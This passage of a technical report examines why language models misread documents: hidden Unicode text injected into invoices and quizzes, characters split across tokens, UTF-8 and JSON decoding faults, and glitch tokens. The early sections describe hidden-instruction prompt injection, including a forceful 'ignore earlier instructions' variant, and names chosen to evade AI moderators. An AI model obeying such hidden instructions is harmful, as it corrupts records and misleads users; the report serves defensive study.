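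Graves collected 8,308 outputs from the five models, including controls without hidden text. A model "complied" only if its reply contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. The table shows compliance rates for the questions with hidden text, averaged over all hint levels. The last two columns also combine runs with and without Python.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
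|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Python helped because a model could write a short program to decode the message instead of reading it directly. Compliance also depended heavily on hints, which these averages don't show. With neither Python nor hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with Python alone the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. With both Python and hints, Opus complied every time with tag characters and 48–68% of the time with zero-width characters, while GPT-5.2 complied almost never with tag characters and 69–70% of the time with zero-width characters.

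The author of a document normally can't add hints to the instructions a company gives its model. For a system that reads invoices, the rates without hints are therefore more relevant than the 100% rate, which mainly shows what a model can decode when told to look.

Graves concludes that Anthropic's models respond more to text hidden in tag characters and OpenAI's to text hidden in zero-width ones, and suggests that this is because their tokenisers differ. Haiku doesn't fit this pattern, and Graves didn't inspect the tokenisers. OpenAI may also remove tag characters before they reach the model. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that it does so for the GPT-5 models in ChatGPT, but Graves used OpenAI's API, which may not have the same filter.

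Graves also tried a more forceful wording that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Sonnet complied 59.6% of the time with this wording and 43.7% with the ordinary one, but the comparison is uneven because the forceful wording always came with full decoding rules, while the ordinary wording was also tested without hints.

Aiersilan and colleagues obtained much higher rates without hints. Their hidden text asked the model to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed phrase at the end. They report that Claude models up to version 4, Gemini Pro models and Grok 4 Fast added the phrase in every trial, although their ratings also draw on other people's reports. In August 2026 they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 directly, and each added it in all six trials.

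The difference may come from what the hidden text asked for. Graves's instructions contradicted the visible question, and a reply containing both answers didn't count as compliance. Hidden instructions to add a line to a homework answer or solve one more algebra problem don't contradict the visible request.

Newer models don't all react the same way. In the August tests, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text, didn't follow it, and warned the user about it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reaction, which fits Aiersilan and colleagues' view that ChatGPT removes the characters.

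### A hidden value in a record

Suppose Zoë Lind's invoice has no printed due date but contains "Due 30 June" in invisible text. If the service removes the text or the model can't read it, the due-date field should stay empty. If the model can read the text, it may well enter 30 June. The hidden text doesn't have to contain instructions, because the company has already asked the model to find the due date.

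Liu and Ming tested services with questions about short passages in PDFs. The page showed one answer, and the extracted text contained another but no instruction to the model. In 100 of the 161 combinations of mismatch and service, the service returned the answer from the extracted text at least once.

In Howard's test, both assistants' replies included a warning that the sixth problem wasn't on the page. A system that accepts only a name, an invoice number, an amount and a due date has no field for such a warning, so the date would enter the company's records without one. If the hidden text gave a second amount, such as €9,500 instead of the printed €950, the record would contain one of them and no sign that the model had received both.

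Strict rules about the output don't reliably stop a model from using hidden text. Aiersilan and colleagues told models to add no reminders or extra lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden request in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash ignored it every time. Telling the models to treat the pasted text as data worked much better, and the hidden request then succeeded in at most one of six trials. However, this only addresses hidden instructions. Codex treated Howard's quiz as data and still solved the sixth problem.

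### Telling a hidden source from an invention

If a due date of 30 June appears in the model's output but not on the page, the next step is to check the text the model received. An ordinary search of that text will find the date if someone wrote it in white letters, but not if they used tag characters. Listing the text's code points with their Unicode names will reveal those characters, as in Language Log's example.

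| On the page? | In the text the model received? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model copied visible content |
| No | Yes, including in invisible characters | Hidden content |
| No | No | Invented content, unless the model worked the value out from other text |

The exception in the last row matters for dates. If an invoice dated 31 May says "payable within 30 days", a due date of 30 June is a calculation.

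The check works only with the exact text that the model received. For 9 of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps, Adobe Acrobat extracted text that differed from the page it displayed. Pdfium, the PDF software in Google's Chrome browser, did so for 22. Someone who copies the text out of Acrobat may therefore miss a date that the AI service extracted and wrongly conclude that the model invented it.

Keeping the original file is also important. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text can discard the evidence that a passage was never visible, such as its position on the page. After conversion, "Due 30 June" hidden in white text looks the same as a printed date. Someone checking the converted text can find where the model got the date, but needs the PDF to tell that a reader couldn't have seen it.

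A second test is to remove the hidden text, leave everything else unchanged and run the request again. Howard's Quiz A served this purpose, and Liu and Ming did the same on a larger scale. In 1,260 runs without the gaps, no service produced the planted answers. If 30 June appears repeatedly with the hidden text and never without it, the hidden text is almost certainly the source. If the date keeps appearing after the text is removed, the model is getting it from somewhere else or making it up. Each version needs more than one run because a model can give different answers to the same request.

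## Split characters that models cannot repeat

A model can also misread text that contains no hidden characters. The phrase ट能 consists of a consonant from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and a Chinese character that means "can" or "ability". In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Qwen2.5 what the phrase meant. The model correctly answered that it had no standard meaning, but wrote � in place of the Devanagari letter. Software shows this replacement character (U+FFFD) where it finds bytes that don't form a character. When Jang and colleagues divided the same phrase into tokens differently, the model correctly described ट as a Devanagari consonant.

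### How a token comes to hold part of a character

Each of the two characters takes three bytes in UTF-8, E0 A4 9F for ट and E8 83 BD for 能. Qwen2.5's tokeniser turns the six bytes into two tokens, but it doesn't put the boundary in the middle:

> E0 A4 | 9F E8 83 BD

The first token contains all but the last byte of ट. The second starts with that byte, followed by all of 能. Both are incomplete tokens, but together they give the right text.

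BPE produces such tokens because it merges frequent neighbouring bytes whether or not they belong to the same character. Many Devanagari letters start with E0 A4, so this pair is frequent in any collection that includes some Hindi. The second token probably comes from 功能, a common Chinese word for "function", whose first character also ends in 9F. BPE can merge 9F with 能 before it builds a single token for the whole word. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that such intermediate tokens stay in the vocabulary after later merges have built longer tokens from them.

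Jang and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might handle incomplete tokens badly. These tokens occur only next to tokens that supply the missing bytes, so the model learns them from a narrow range of contexts. Their stray bytes are also ambiguous. The byte 9F can end ट, 功, the Japanese ミ and many other characters with unrelated meanings, and the model can identify the character only from the neighbouring token. It may fail if that neighbour did not appear in that position during training.

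### Building the test phrases

To test this idea, Jang and colleagues sorted the incomplete tokens of five models into prefixes, which end in the middle of a character, and suffixes, which start in the middle of one. They joined each prefix to the suffixes with the right number of bytes to complete its last character. They then decoded each pair to text, tokenised the text again and kept the pair only if this produced the same two tokens. They needed this check because the merge order can make the tokeniser split the text elsewhere, which would make the pair useless for the test.

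From the remaining pairs, they picked those that mix two scripts, because they assumed the model had hardly ever seen such characters side by side. They call these pairs "improbable bigrams".

Poorly trained tokens can cause similar failures by themselves, so Jang and colleagues estimated from the vectors how well each model had learned its tokens and discarded the lower half of every vocabulary. They also matched each test pair with a control pair of two complete tokens, each ranked just below the incomplete token it replaced.

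They put every phrase into four prompts. The first asks the model to repeat the phrase exactly, and the second asks what it means. The third says that the user heard about the phrase today and asks whether the model knows its meaning. The fourth contains a short Python program with a list of five usernames, the second of which is the phrase, and asks for the output of a line that prints the first two. This last prompt is the closest to data extraction, since the model has to copy a value from a list without comment.

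A phrase counted as a failure only if the model didn't reproduce it correctly in any of the four answers.

| Model | Incomplete tokens in the vocabulary | Failures with incomplete tokens | Failures with control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1,224 | 48 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Exaone 3.0 (7.8B) | 1,222 | 77 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 1,320 | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,307 | 52 of 71 | 1 of 71 |
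| Command-R | 2,956 | 49 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

These figures understate how often a single request goes wrong. If a model repeats a phrase correctly when asked to but garbles it in the list of usernames, the phrase counts as a success.

The control pairs matched the test pairs in training but not necessarily in script. So this comparison alone can't show whether the models failed because of the split characters or because Hindi next to Chinese is strange even when no characters are split.

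### The same phrases with a boundary between the characters

A second experiment separates the two explanations. Qwen2.5's suffix token also appears in サーミ能, which the tokeniser divides into サー plus the first two bytes of ミ, and the last byte of ミ plus 能. Jang and colleagues split this phrase into サー, ミ and 能, tokenised each part separately and joined the results, so that no token combined part of one character with another. A program does the same thing by mistake when it joins the token lists of 4071 and 982.

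| Model | Failures with standard tokenisation | Failures with alternative tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 55% |

Since both columns use the same phrases, the mixture of scripts can't explain why Llama 3.1's failures fell from 48% to 5%. The alternative tokenisation even had two disadvantages. The model had not seen text divided this way, and it had to reproduce more tokens to get a phrase right. (Models often cope quite well with unfamiliar divisions.)

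Jang and colleagues blame incomplete tokens, but the experiment fits a slightly narrower conclusion better, that the problem lies with tokens that straddle two characters. Those were the only tokens it removed, since a rare letter with no token of its own stays in pieces even when the tokeniser processes it separately. Exaone and Qwen2.5 still failed fairly often, and more than they did with their control pairs. The odd mixture of scripts may well explain some of these remaining failures.

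Command-R is the exception, and nobody has shown that split characters cause its failures. Its phrases were unusual: all 100 contained Hebrew characters, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. The alternative tokenisation did harm on these 81. To check whether this combination was the cause, Jang and colleagues tested 38 Hebrew-Korean pairs on Llama 3.1, which failed on 32 with standard tokenisation and on 20 with the alternative. The alternative therefore helped Llama, but 20 failures out of 38 is still far above its usual 5%, which suggests that such phrases are hard however the tokeniser divides them. Command-R's vocabulary is also about twice as large as those of the other models, which Jang and colleagues mention as a possible cause but could not test.

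The researchers measured only repetition. They noticed that models sometimes confidently explained terms that probably don't exist, but they couldn't score these explanations, partly because the phrases came from so many languages.

Jang and colleagues also chose the phrases because they were unlikely to occur. A Chinese invoice will hardly ever have a Devanagari letter directly before 能, so the 48% failure rate does not show how often models fail on ordinary invoices. In usernames, however, people can choose any characters they like. The researchers suggest that someone could pick an unrepeatable name to escape an AI moderator, which would have to write the name correctly to act against the account. Which names work depends on the model, since another vocabulary may split the same name harmlessly. Replacing the model therefore also changes which names cause trouble.

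### Newer models

All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. However, tokens that cross character boundaries still exist. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, found them in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. One combines a space with D0, the first byte of many Cyrillic letters. Another contains the whole Cyrillic letter о and the first byte of the next letter.

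In the closest recent test, *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), Moon, Oba and colleagues gave models a Chinese, Japanese or Korean sentence that broke off partway through a character's bytes, and checked whether the models supplied the rest. They also ran the test without the sentence, accepting any valid character. The table shows five of the ten open models they tested.

| Model | Output was valid UTF-8 | Output completed the right character |
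|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 89.8% | 0.5% |

Qwen 3.5, the newest of them, was by far the best at producing valid text but one of the worst at producing the right character. Moon and colleagues attribute such results to vocabulary size. When a model has a small vocabulary, many characters are split into bytes during training, so the model gets more training on producing characters byte by byte.

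The low scores overstate the problem, because a model with a large vocabulary rarely has to complete a character from separate bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.4% of Chinese characters are never processed byte by byte in the later Qwen3.8. Models have probably had the least practice with the rare characters in names.

Some copying failures have causes other than tokenisation. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long, deliberately repetitive strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, often on more than half of the longer ones. When they repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some symbols at random, accuracy fell as more of the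 blocks stayed identical.

They think the models copy by looking for an earlier passage that resembles the last few tokens and continuing from there, which fails when several passages look alike. On this account, the fault lies in how models represent positions. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports similar errors in Qwen3.5. When given one character repeated 300 times, the model sometimes wrote too many copies, sometimes stopped too early and sometimes returned nothing. It never returned an empty answer for random strings.

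A model could therefore reproduce a column of nearly identical meter readings incorrectly even if every token is complete. Jang and colleagues' second experiment offers a way to tell the causes apart. If an error disappears when only the token boundaries move, it is a tokenisation error.

### Why a model can output invalid text

The same incomplete tokens can appear in a model's output. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that any vocabulary with at least one token that isn't valid UTF-8 can produce text that isn't valid UTF-8. This is because a model can output any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including a single token. For example, if the vocabulary contains the token E0 A4, the model can output those two bytes, which do not form a character, and then stop.

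The proof covers nearly all current models. It applies to byte-level vocabularies, such as those of OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3. Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 use a "byte-fallback" vocabulary, in which the only tokens that aren't valid text are single bytes used to spell out rare characters. This rules out tokens like 9F能, but a single byte such as E0 is invalid on its own, so these models can also output broken text.

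The theorem establishes what can happen, but not how often. Models learn to avoid invalid sequences during training, but this takes time. When Moon and colleagues trained a small model on 80 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, while its ability to finish characters validly levelled off only after about 4.2 billion.

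For a system that extracts names, a valid but wrong character is a worse error than invalid output, because checking the encoding won't reveal it. Moon and colleagues' own model completed the right character only about 60% of the time. In 43 tests, they gave it just the first byte of a four-byte character it had never seen. Each time it produced the same emoji, two pink hearts, the only four-byte character in its training data. Software can block tokens that would make the output invalid, but Moon and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a model choose the right character.

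### Damage from decoding one token at a time

Even if a model outputs exactly the right tokens, the program that displays them can still garble the text. Chat services usually send out an answer as the model produces it. If a program decodes each token as it arrives, the two tokens of ट能 give � and then �能, and joining these pieces doesn't restore the letter. Firestone and colleagues state this as a general result. For some tokens s and t,

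> decode(s followed by t) ≠ decode(s) followed by decode(t)

In 2023 a user of Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running models, reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had the same problem for the same reason, and all adopted much the same fix. Each program keeps the recent tokens and decodes them again together whenever a new one arrives. If the result ends in �, it waits for more tokens before sending anything. With ट能, it would hold back the first token, then decode both tokens together and send the two characters at once.

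The fix works only as long as one program has all the tokens. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, one of OpenAI's tokenisers divides the opening word of the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit hymn collection, into twelve tokens. If a program decodes the first five and the last seven separately, the name of the fire god Agni in that word loses its n. The code also cannot send bytes it is still holding when the answer ends, so if a model reaches its length limit in the middle of a character, that character is lost without any visible sign.

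### JSON output

Companies that extract fields from documents usually want the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Many use constrained decoding, in which software rules out every token that would break the format before the model picks the next one. Firestone and colleagues found that two such tools, Synchromesh and SynCode, had trouble with emoji and mathematical symbols because they checked characters rather than bytes. A tokeniser may split the symbol ∀ into two tokens, one for the bytes E2 88 and one for the byte 80. The tool has to allow the second token after the first, although neither is a complete character.

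A rewritten version of SynCode checks bytes. In a test where the model had to answer each of 100 tweets with one of three emoji, the old version crashed every time and the new one never did. With the new version, the model chose the right emoji for 62% of the tweets, but that figure depends on how well the model interpreted them.

A different fault in constrained decoding affects ordinary European names. JSON lets a program write ë either directly or as the escape sequence \u00eb, which gives the code point in hexadecimal. Xiao (2026), in *OpenAI won't let you "escape" freely in JSON mode*, found that the escaped form fails with OpenAI's models on both OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's Azure. Once the model has written \u00, JSON mode apparently allows only the endings of control characters, such as 00 or 1f. The model then often writes \u0000 followed by the digits it was about to write,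 so Zoë becomes "Zo" followed by an invisible null character and "eb".

Xiao asked GPT-4o on Azure for the escaped forms of accented letters 2,380 times. Without JSON mode, five answers were wrong, all at settings that make the output very random. With JSON mode, all 2,380 were wrong. When Xiao let the model write out its reasoning first, it often stated the correct sequence and then gave a wrong one. The error occurred with OpenAI's models on Azure up to GPT-5.2. It didn't occur with GPT-OSS-20B on Xiao's own server, although that model's tokeniser treats single letters the same way as GPT-4o's. This suggests that the services' format rules cause the error, rather than the tokeniser, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

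The rate of 100% comes from prompts that demanded escape sequences. In normal use the error seems to be intermittent. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ* reports that identical prompts only sometimes returned damaged Danish words. According to Xiao, models tend to use escape sequences when the examples in the prompt contain them, and Python's standard JSON function writes them by default. Writing the accented letters directly in the examples avoids the problem.

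The damaged name is valid JSON and valid UTF-8, so format checks accept it. Xiao's company noticed the fault only because its PostgreSQL database rejects null characters. The text is hard to repair afterwards because the error takes several forms. A user in another thread, *GPT 4.1 Character Encoding Issues?*, reported getting \u000f6 for ö and found no method that recovered the intended letter in every case.

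### Merges that respect character boundaries

Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, propose a small change to BPE training that prevents tokens like 9F能. BPE may merge bytes within one character, from left to right, and may merge complete characters with each other, but it may not merge a complete character with part of another. E0 A4 can still become a token, because BPE needs it to build Devanagari letters.

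Land and Arnett trained tokenisers with vocabularies of 64,000 tokens for each of 12 languages, with and without the rule. They used two sets of OpenAI's rules for splitting text before merging. They also tried their own encoding, SCRIPT, which replaces UTF-8 bytes with two starting tokens per character, one for its group of related characters and one for its place in the group. The table gives averages over the languages.

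| Encoding and splitting rules | Tokens with part of a character, ordinary BPE | The same, with the rule | Tokens per character, ordinary BPE | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, GPT-4 | 1,678 | 209 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Bytes, GPT-4o | 5,193 | 183 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| SCRIPT, own rules | 6,048 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.289 |
| SCRIPT, GPT-4o | 8,062 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.280 |

The rule makes tokenised texts very slightly shorter, and training takes about as long as before. The tokens left in the first two rows must be fragments of single characters, since the rule excludes all others.

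Thai raises the average in the second row considerably. Most Thai letters begin with the same two bytes, E0 B8, and ordinary BPE merged these early with the common letters before them. Later merges built on those tokens, until 42,831 of the 64,000 tokens contained an incomplete character. GPT-4o's tokeniser, which covers many languages, has 874 tokens that mix whole and partial characters.

A developer can't just delete such tokens from a finished vocabulary. Didenko explains that GPT-OSS uses the token for a space plus the byte D0 to build many tokens for a space plus a Cyrillic letter, so removing it would make those tokens unreachable. Changing the token boundaries would also give the model sequences it wasn't trained on. The rule is therefore mainly useful for new models. Land and Arnett measured the tokenisers but trained no language models with them, so it is not yet known whether such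 a model would repeat ट能 more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues removed every merged token from Qwen3.8-27B, leaving a vocabulary of 256 bytes and some control tokens. After further training, the model did better at tasks that involve single characters, and its score on one set of Chinese tasks rose from 81.6 to 93.9. But it produced Chinese text at only about a quarter of the original speed, and Zhang and colleagues list broken UTF-8 among its typical faults. A model that picks each byte separately has more chances to start one character and finish with bytes from another.

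## Vocabulary entries that models misread

A model can also misread tokens made up entirely of complete characters. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username with its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) recounts that Jessica Rumbelow found such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2023 and noticed that their vectors lay unusually close to the average of all vectors. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later model in the GPT-3 family returned "Distribute" when asked to repeat the name. A name-extraction system that made the same error would record "Distribute" instead of the username.

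### Different texts for the tokeniser and the model

Developers train the tokeniser before the model, usually on a smaller collection of text. A string that is frequent in that collection gets an entry in the vocabulary, even if the model's own training text hardly contains it. BPE counts every occurrence of a pair of tokens, even if they all come from the same document, so one peculiar file can be enough to create an entry. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo traced some odd tokens of StarCoder2, a programming model, to its public training data. Several very long ones came from a single document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for the German of eastern Switzerland, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

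The problem gets worse when developers take over another model's tokeniser. Land and Bartolo tested the thousand or so most suspicious entries of each model and counted those it had clearly not learned:

| Model | Tokeniser | Unlearned entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | its own, trained on the same data as the model | 10 |
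| OLMo 1.7 | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

SolidGoldMagikarp was among the unlearned entries of GPT-J and Phi-2 but not of GPT-2 itself.

Such an entry has a useless vector because training never improved it. Each row of the vector table starts with small random numbers, and in most models training improves a row only when its token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step, so an unused row drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its random starting values. Either way, the row contains nothing about the string's meaning or spelling, and the model's later layers were never trained to process it.

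### Finding the entries from the model's weights

A simple way to look for unlearned tokens is to compute the length of every vector in the embedding table and list the shortest. This doesn't work for models that use the same table for input and output, because training then changes every row at every step. To predict the next token, a model scores every token in the vocabulary, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Tokens that are never the right answer are repeatedly pushed in the same direction, so the vectors of unused tokens end up pointing roughly the same way.

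For these models, Land and Bartolo first average the vectors of some tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders. If u is this average and e is the vector of another token, they calculate

> C = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

C is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge, so the tokens with the lowest C are the most suspicious.

They then check the top 2% of suspects with prompts that ask the model to repeat a string. A normal token gets a high probability in these prompts, so they count a suspect as confirmed if its probability is below 1% in all of them. In OLMo, testing the entire vocabulary confirmed only 16 more tokens than testing the top 2%. Across the models in the study, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

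Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the weights of commercial models, so they tested the models with suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of these strings wrong, and some then couldn't distinguish their wrong answer from the original string. GPT-4o has a different tokeniser with its own problem entries. One is 頃, an ordinary Japanese character used in expressions of time, which appeared to make the model output its end-of-text token.

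Checking vector length can also miss glitch tokens. GPT-OSS has about 936 very short vectors, and Finke found that they belong to reserved tokens, some single bytes and one garbled byte sequence. But the vocabulary also contains Chinese advertising phrases that the model often can't translate, and many of these have unusually long vectors. Finke doesn't know why, and a reader of the post objected that vector length isn't conclusive because too many things affect it.

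Testing every token avoids the problem, but Li and colleagues report that it typically took more than a week per model. They saved time by looking for clusters, since the vectors of glitch tokens tend to lie close together. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what to output next. This method relies on the model's behaviour rather than on a pattern in the vectors, and it found glitch tokens more accurately than earlier methods in tests on ten models.

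### "Fortawesome" and the three tests

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example that could easily occur in a company's data. When they asked a model about "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens, it described a library of icons for websites. When they removed the space, the name became a single glitch token, "fortawesome", and the model described a game about building forts. The game is invented, but a reader who had never heard of the icons would have no reason to doubt it.

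To find such tokens, Tang and colleagues gave ten open models three tasks for every entry in their vocabularies:

- repeat the string exactly
- spell it character by character
- count its characters

They call a token normal if the model passes all three tests and a glitch token if it fails any. For incomplete tokens that don't form valid text, the model has to spell and count bytes. The table shows the results. The share of each vocabulary that failed the repetition test is calculated from their counts.

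| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one test | Failed repetition | Failed only counting, as a share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.86% | 6.8% | 19.51% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,256 | 12.38% | 7.8% | 15.05% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 12.50% | 7.0% | 20.86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.20% | 7.9% | 16.72% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 262,144 | 13.75% | 8.3% | 17.99% |
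| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 14.20% | 7.4% | 23.02% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 15.80% | 8.6% | 21.75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 128,256 | 17.17% | 9.1% | 24.73% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 262,144 | 18.42% | 9.0% | 27.20% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 19.50% | 9.6% | 29.49% |

The rate of 11.86–19.50% includes tokens that failed only a letter-counting test, and a system that copies names and amounts doesn't need to count letters. These made up between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues defend including the test, arguing that the failures aren't simply a general weakness at counting because the models counted correctly for at least 80% of their vocabularies. For data extraction, the repetition column is more relevant, and its rates are roughly half as high.

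Even the number of repetition failures depends heavily on the test. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found 6,425 tokens that the chat version of Llama 2 (7B) couldn't repeat. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) found 4,743 with a slightly different prompt, which included the beginning of the answer. *GlitchCleaner* had also excluded 229 unsuitable tokens beforehand, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With Land and Bartolo's much stricter criterion, the number for Llama 2 (7B) was 20.

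Many of the tokens that fail can't be rare in the training text. Li and colleagues' examples include "wurden", a very common German verb form that Llama 2 (13B) repeated as "werden", and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which Vicuna spelled h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n. A model may handle these tokens well in a sentence and fail only when it has to treat them as isolated strings. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1's two versions have the same vocabulary, but the smaller failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878.

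Some errors suggest that a model has learned what a token means but not how to write it. Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to spell "ispiele", the end of the German word for "examples", and it answered e-x-i-m-p-l-e. With SolidGoldMagikarp, by contrast, the model seems to have learned almost nothing about the token. Either kind of error produces a wrong record in a system that has to copy a product name exactly.

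### Why deleting merges damages other words

If a model can't handle a token, one remedy is to stop the tokeniser from producing it. For example, deleting the merge that creates "fortawesome" would split the word into smaller tokens, which the model may process better.

Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge of every glitch token in two models. In Llama 3.1 (8B), this repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, there were roughly 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new failures, and the glitch rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

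The new failures occur because the tokeniser builds longer tokens from some glitch tokens, like the incomplete ones in GPT-OSS. Without the merge for "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8, the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on a word it previously handled correctly. Few people will ever type "rastructure" by itself, so removing the merge fixes an error that users would rarely encounter but causes one in an ordinary word.

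Tang and colleagues tried splitting the tokens further by also deleting the merges that build the pieces, and then the merges one level below those. The share of repaired tokens rose in some models and fell in others, while the damage to normal tokens grew each time.

### Replacing tokens one at a time

GlitchPatch changes the tokeniser's output, not the tokeniser itself. After the tokeniser has turned a text into numbers, a small program looks up each number in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any it finds with the numbers of several normal tokens that spell the same string. The program replaces the token for "Rastructure" when it appears by itself, but "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because the tokeniser has already built it before the program runs.

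The table has to be prepared separately for each model. For every glitch token, GlitchPatch lists the ways to divide its bytes among normal tokens, using at most eight additional tokens. It considers any normal tokens that fit, not just the pieces from which BPE originally built the string. Using only those BPE pieces reduced the share of repaired tokens in Qwen3.8 from 87.50% to 73.82%.

There can be too many divisions to test them all, so GlitchPatch first estimates how often the model fails on the individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs. It then tries the eight most promising divisions in complete prompts. A division must pass one prompt each for repeating, spelling and counting. GlitchPatch scores the remaining candidates on 12 other prompts with the formula

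> U = F / m − κ × R / m₊ − λ × Δ / B

m is the number of prompts, 12, and m₊ is the number that the model passed with the original token. F is the number of failures that the new division repairs, and R is the number of previously correct answers that it spoils. Δ is the number of additional tokens, and B is the limit of eight. The weights κ and λ are 2 and 0.02, so the penalty is large for spoiling a correct answer and very small for lengthening the sequence.

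Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. Splitting that token into three fixes 6 of the 8 failures and breaks none of the correct answers. The split scores 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 2/8, or 0.495. If it also broke one of the four correct answers, the score would fall by 2 × 1/4, to −0.005. GlitchPatch accepts only scores above 0.05, so it would reject the split in the second case despite the six fixes. The best candidate must then pass all four final prompts, or the original token stays.

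A simpler rule is to spell out every glitch token in single characters or bytes. When Tang and colleagues tested this on three models, it repaired at most 54% of the tokens, even without a limit on length. GlitchPatch repaired 85–89% in the same models. Repair evidently requires pieces that the model handles well, and single characters or bytes don't always meet that requirement.

### How well the replacements work

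Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The final tests used new wording but covered repeating, spelling and counting, the same skills GlitchPatch had used to choose the replacements, so a high score on them is less surprising than it would be on unrelated tasks.

By design, GlitchPatch never changes a normal token, so a text without glitch tokens reaches the model exactly as before. Replacing a glitch token could still make the model misread the words next to it, so Tang and colleagues tested three models with 500 sentences each, asking about the rest of the sentence. Of the 1,500 answers, 6 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

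They also tried more realistic tasks on five models, with 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens for each:

| Task | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence containing the token exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

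These gains are better evidence than the 85.10%, because GlitchPatch didn't select its replacements for these tasks. After the repair, the models still got about a third of the sentences wrong in the copying task, which is the closest to data extraction. A small model may also make mistakes when it copies an ordinary sentence of 15 to 25 tokens, and Tang and colleagues give no results for the same tasks with normal tokens, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors come from glitch tokens.

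In Qwen3.8, 5% of glitch tokens have no replacement. These are mostly short pieces and single bytes that can't be written with other tokens. Developers must also rebuild the table whenever they change the model's weights, and rebuilding took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight processors. The method also requires control over the token numbers, so a company that sends ordinary text to a commercial model can't use it unless the provider installs it.

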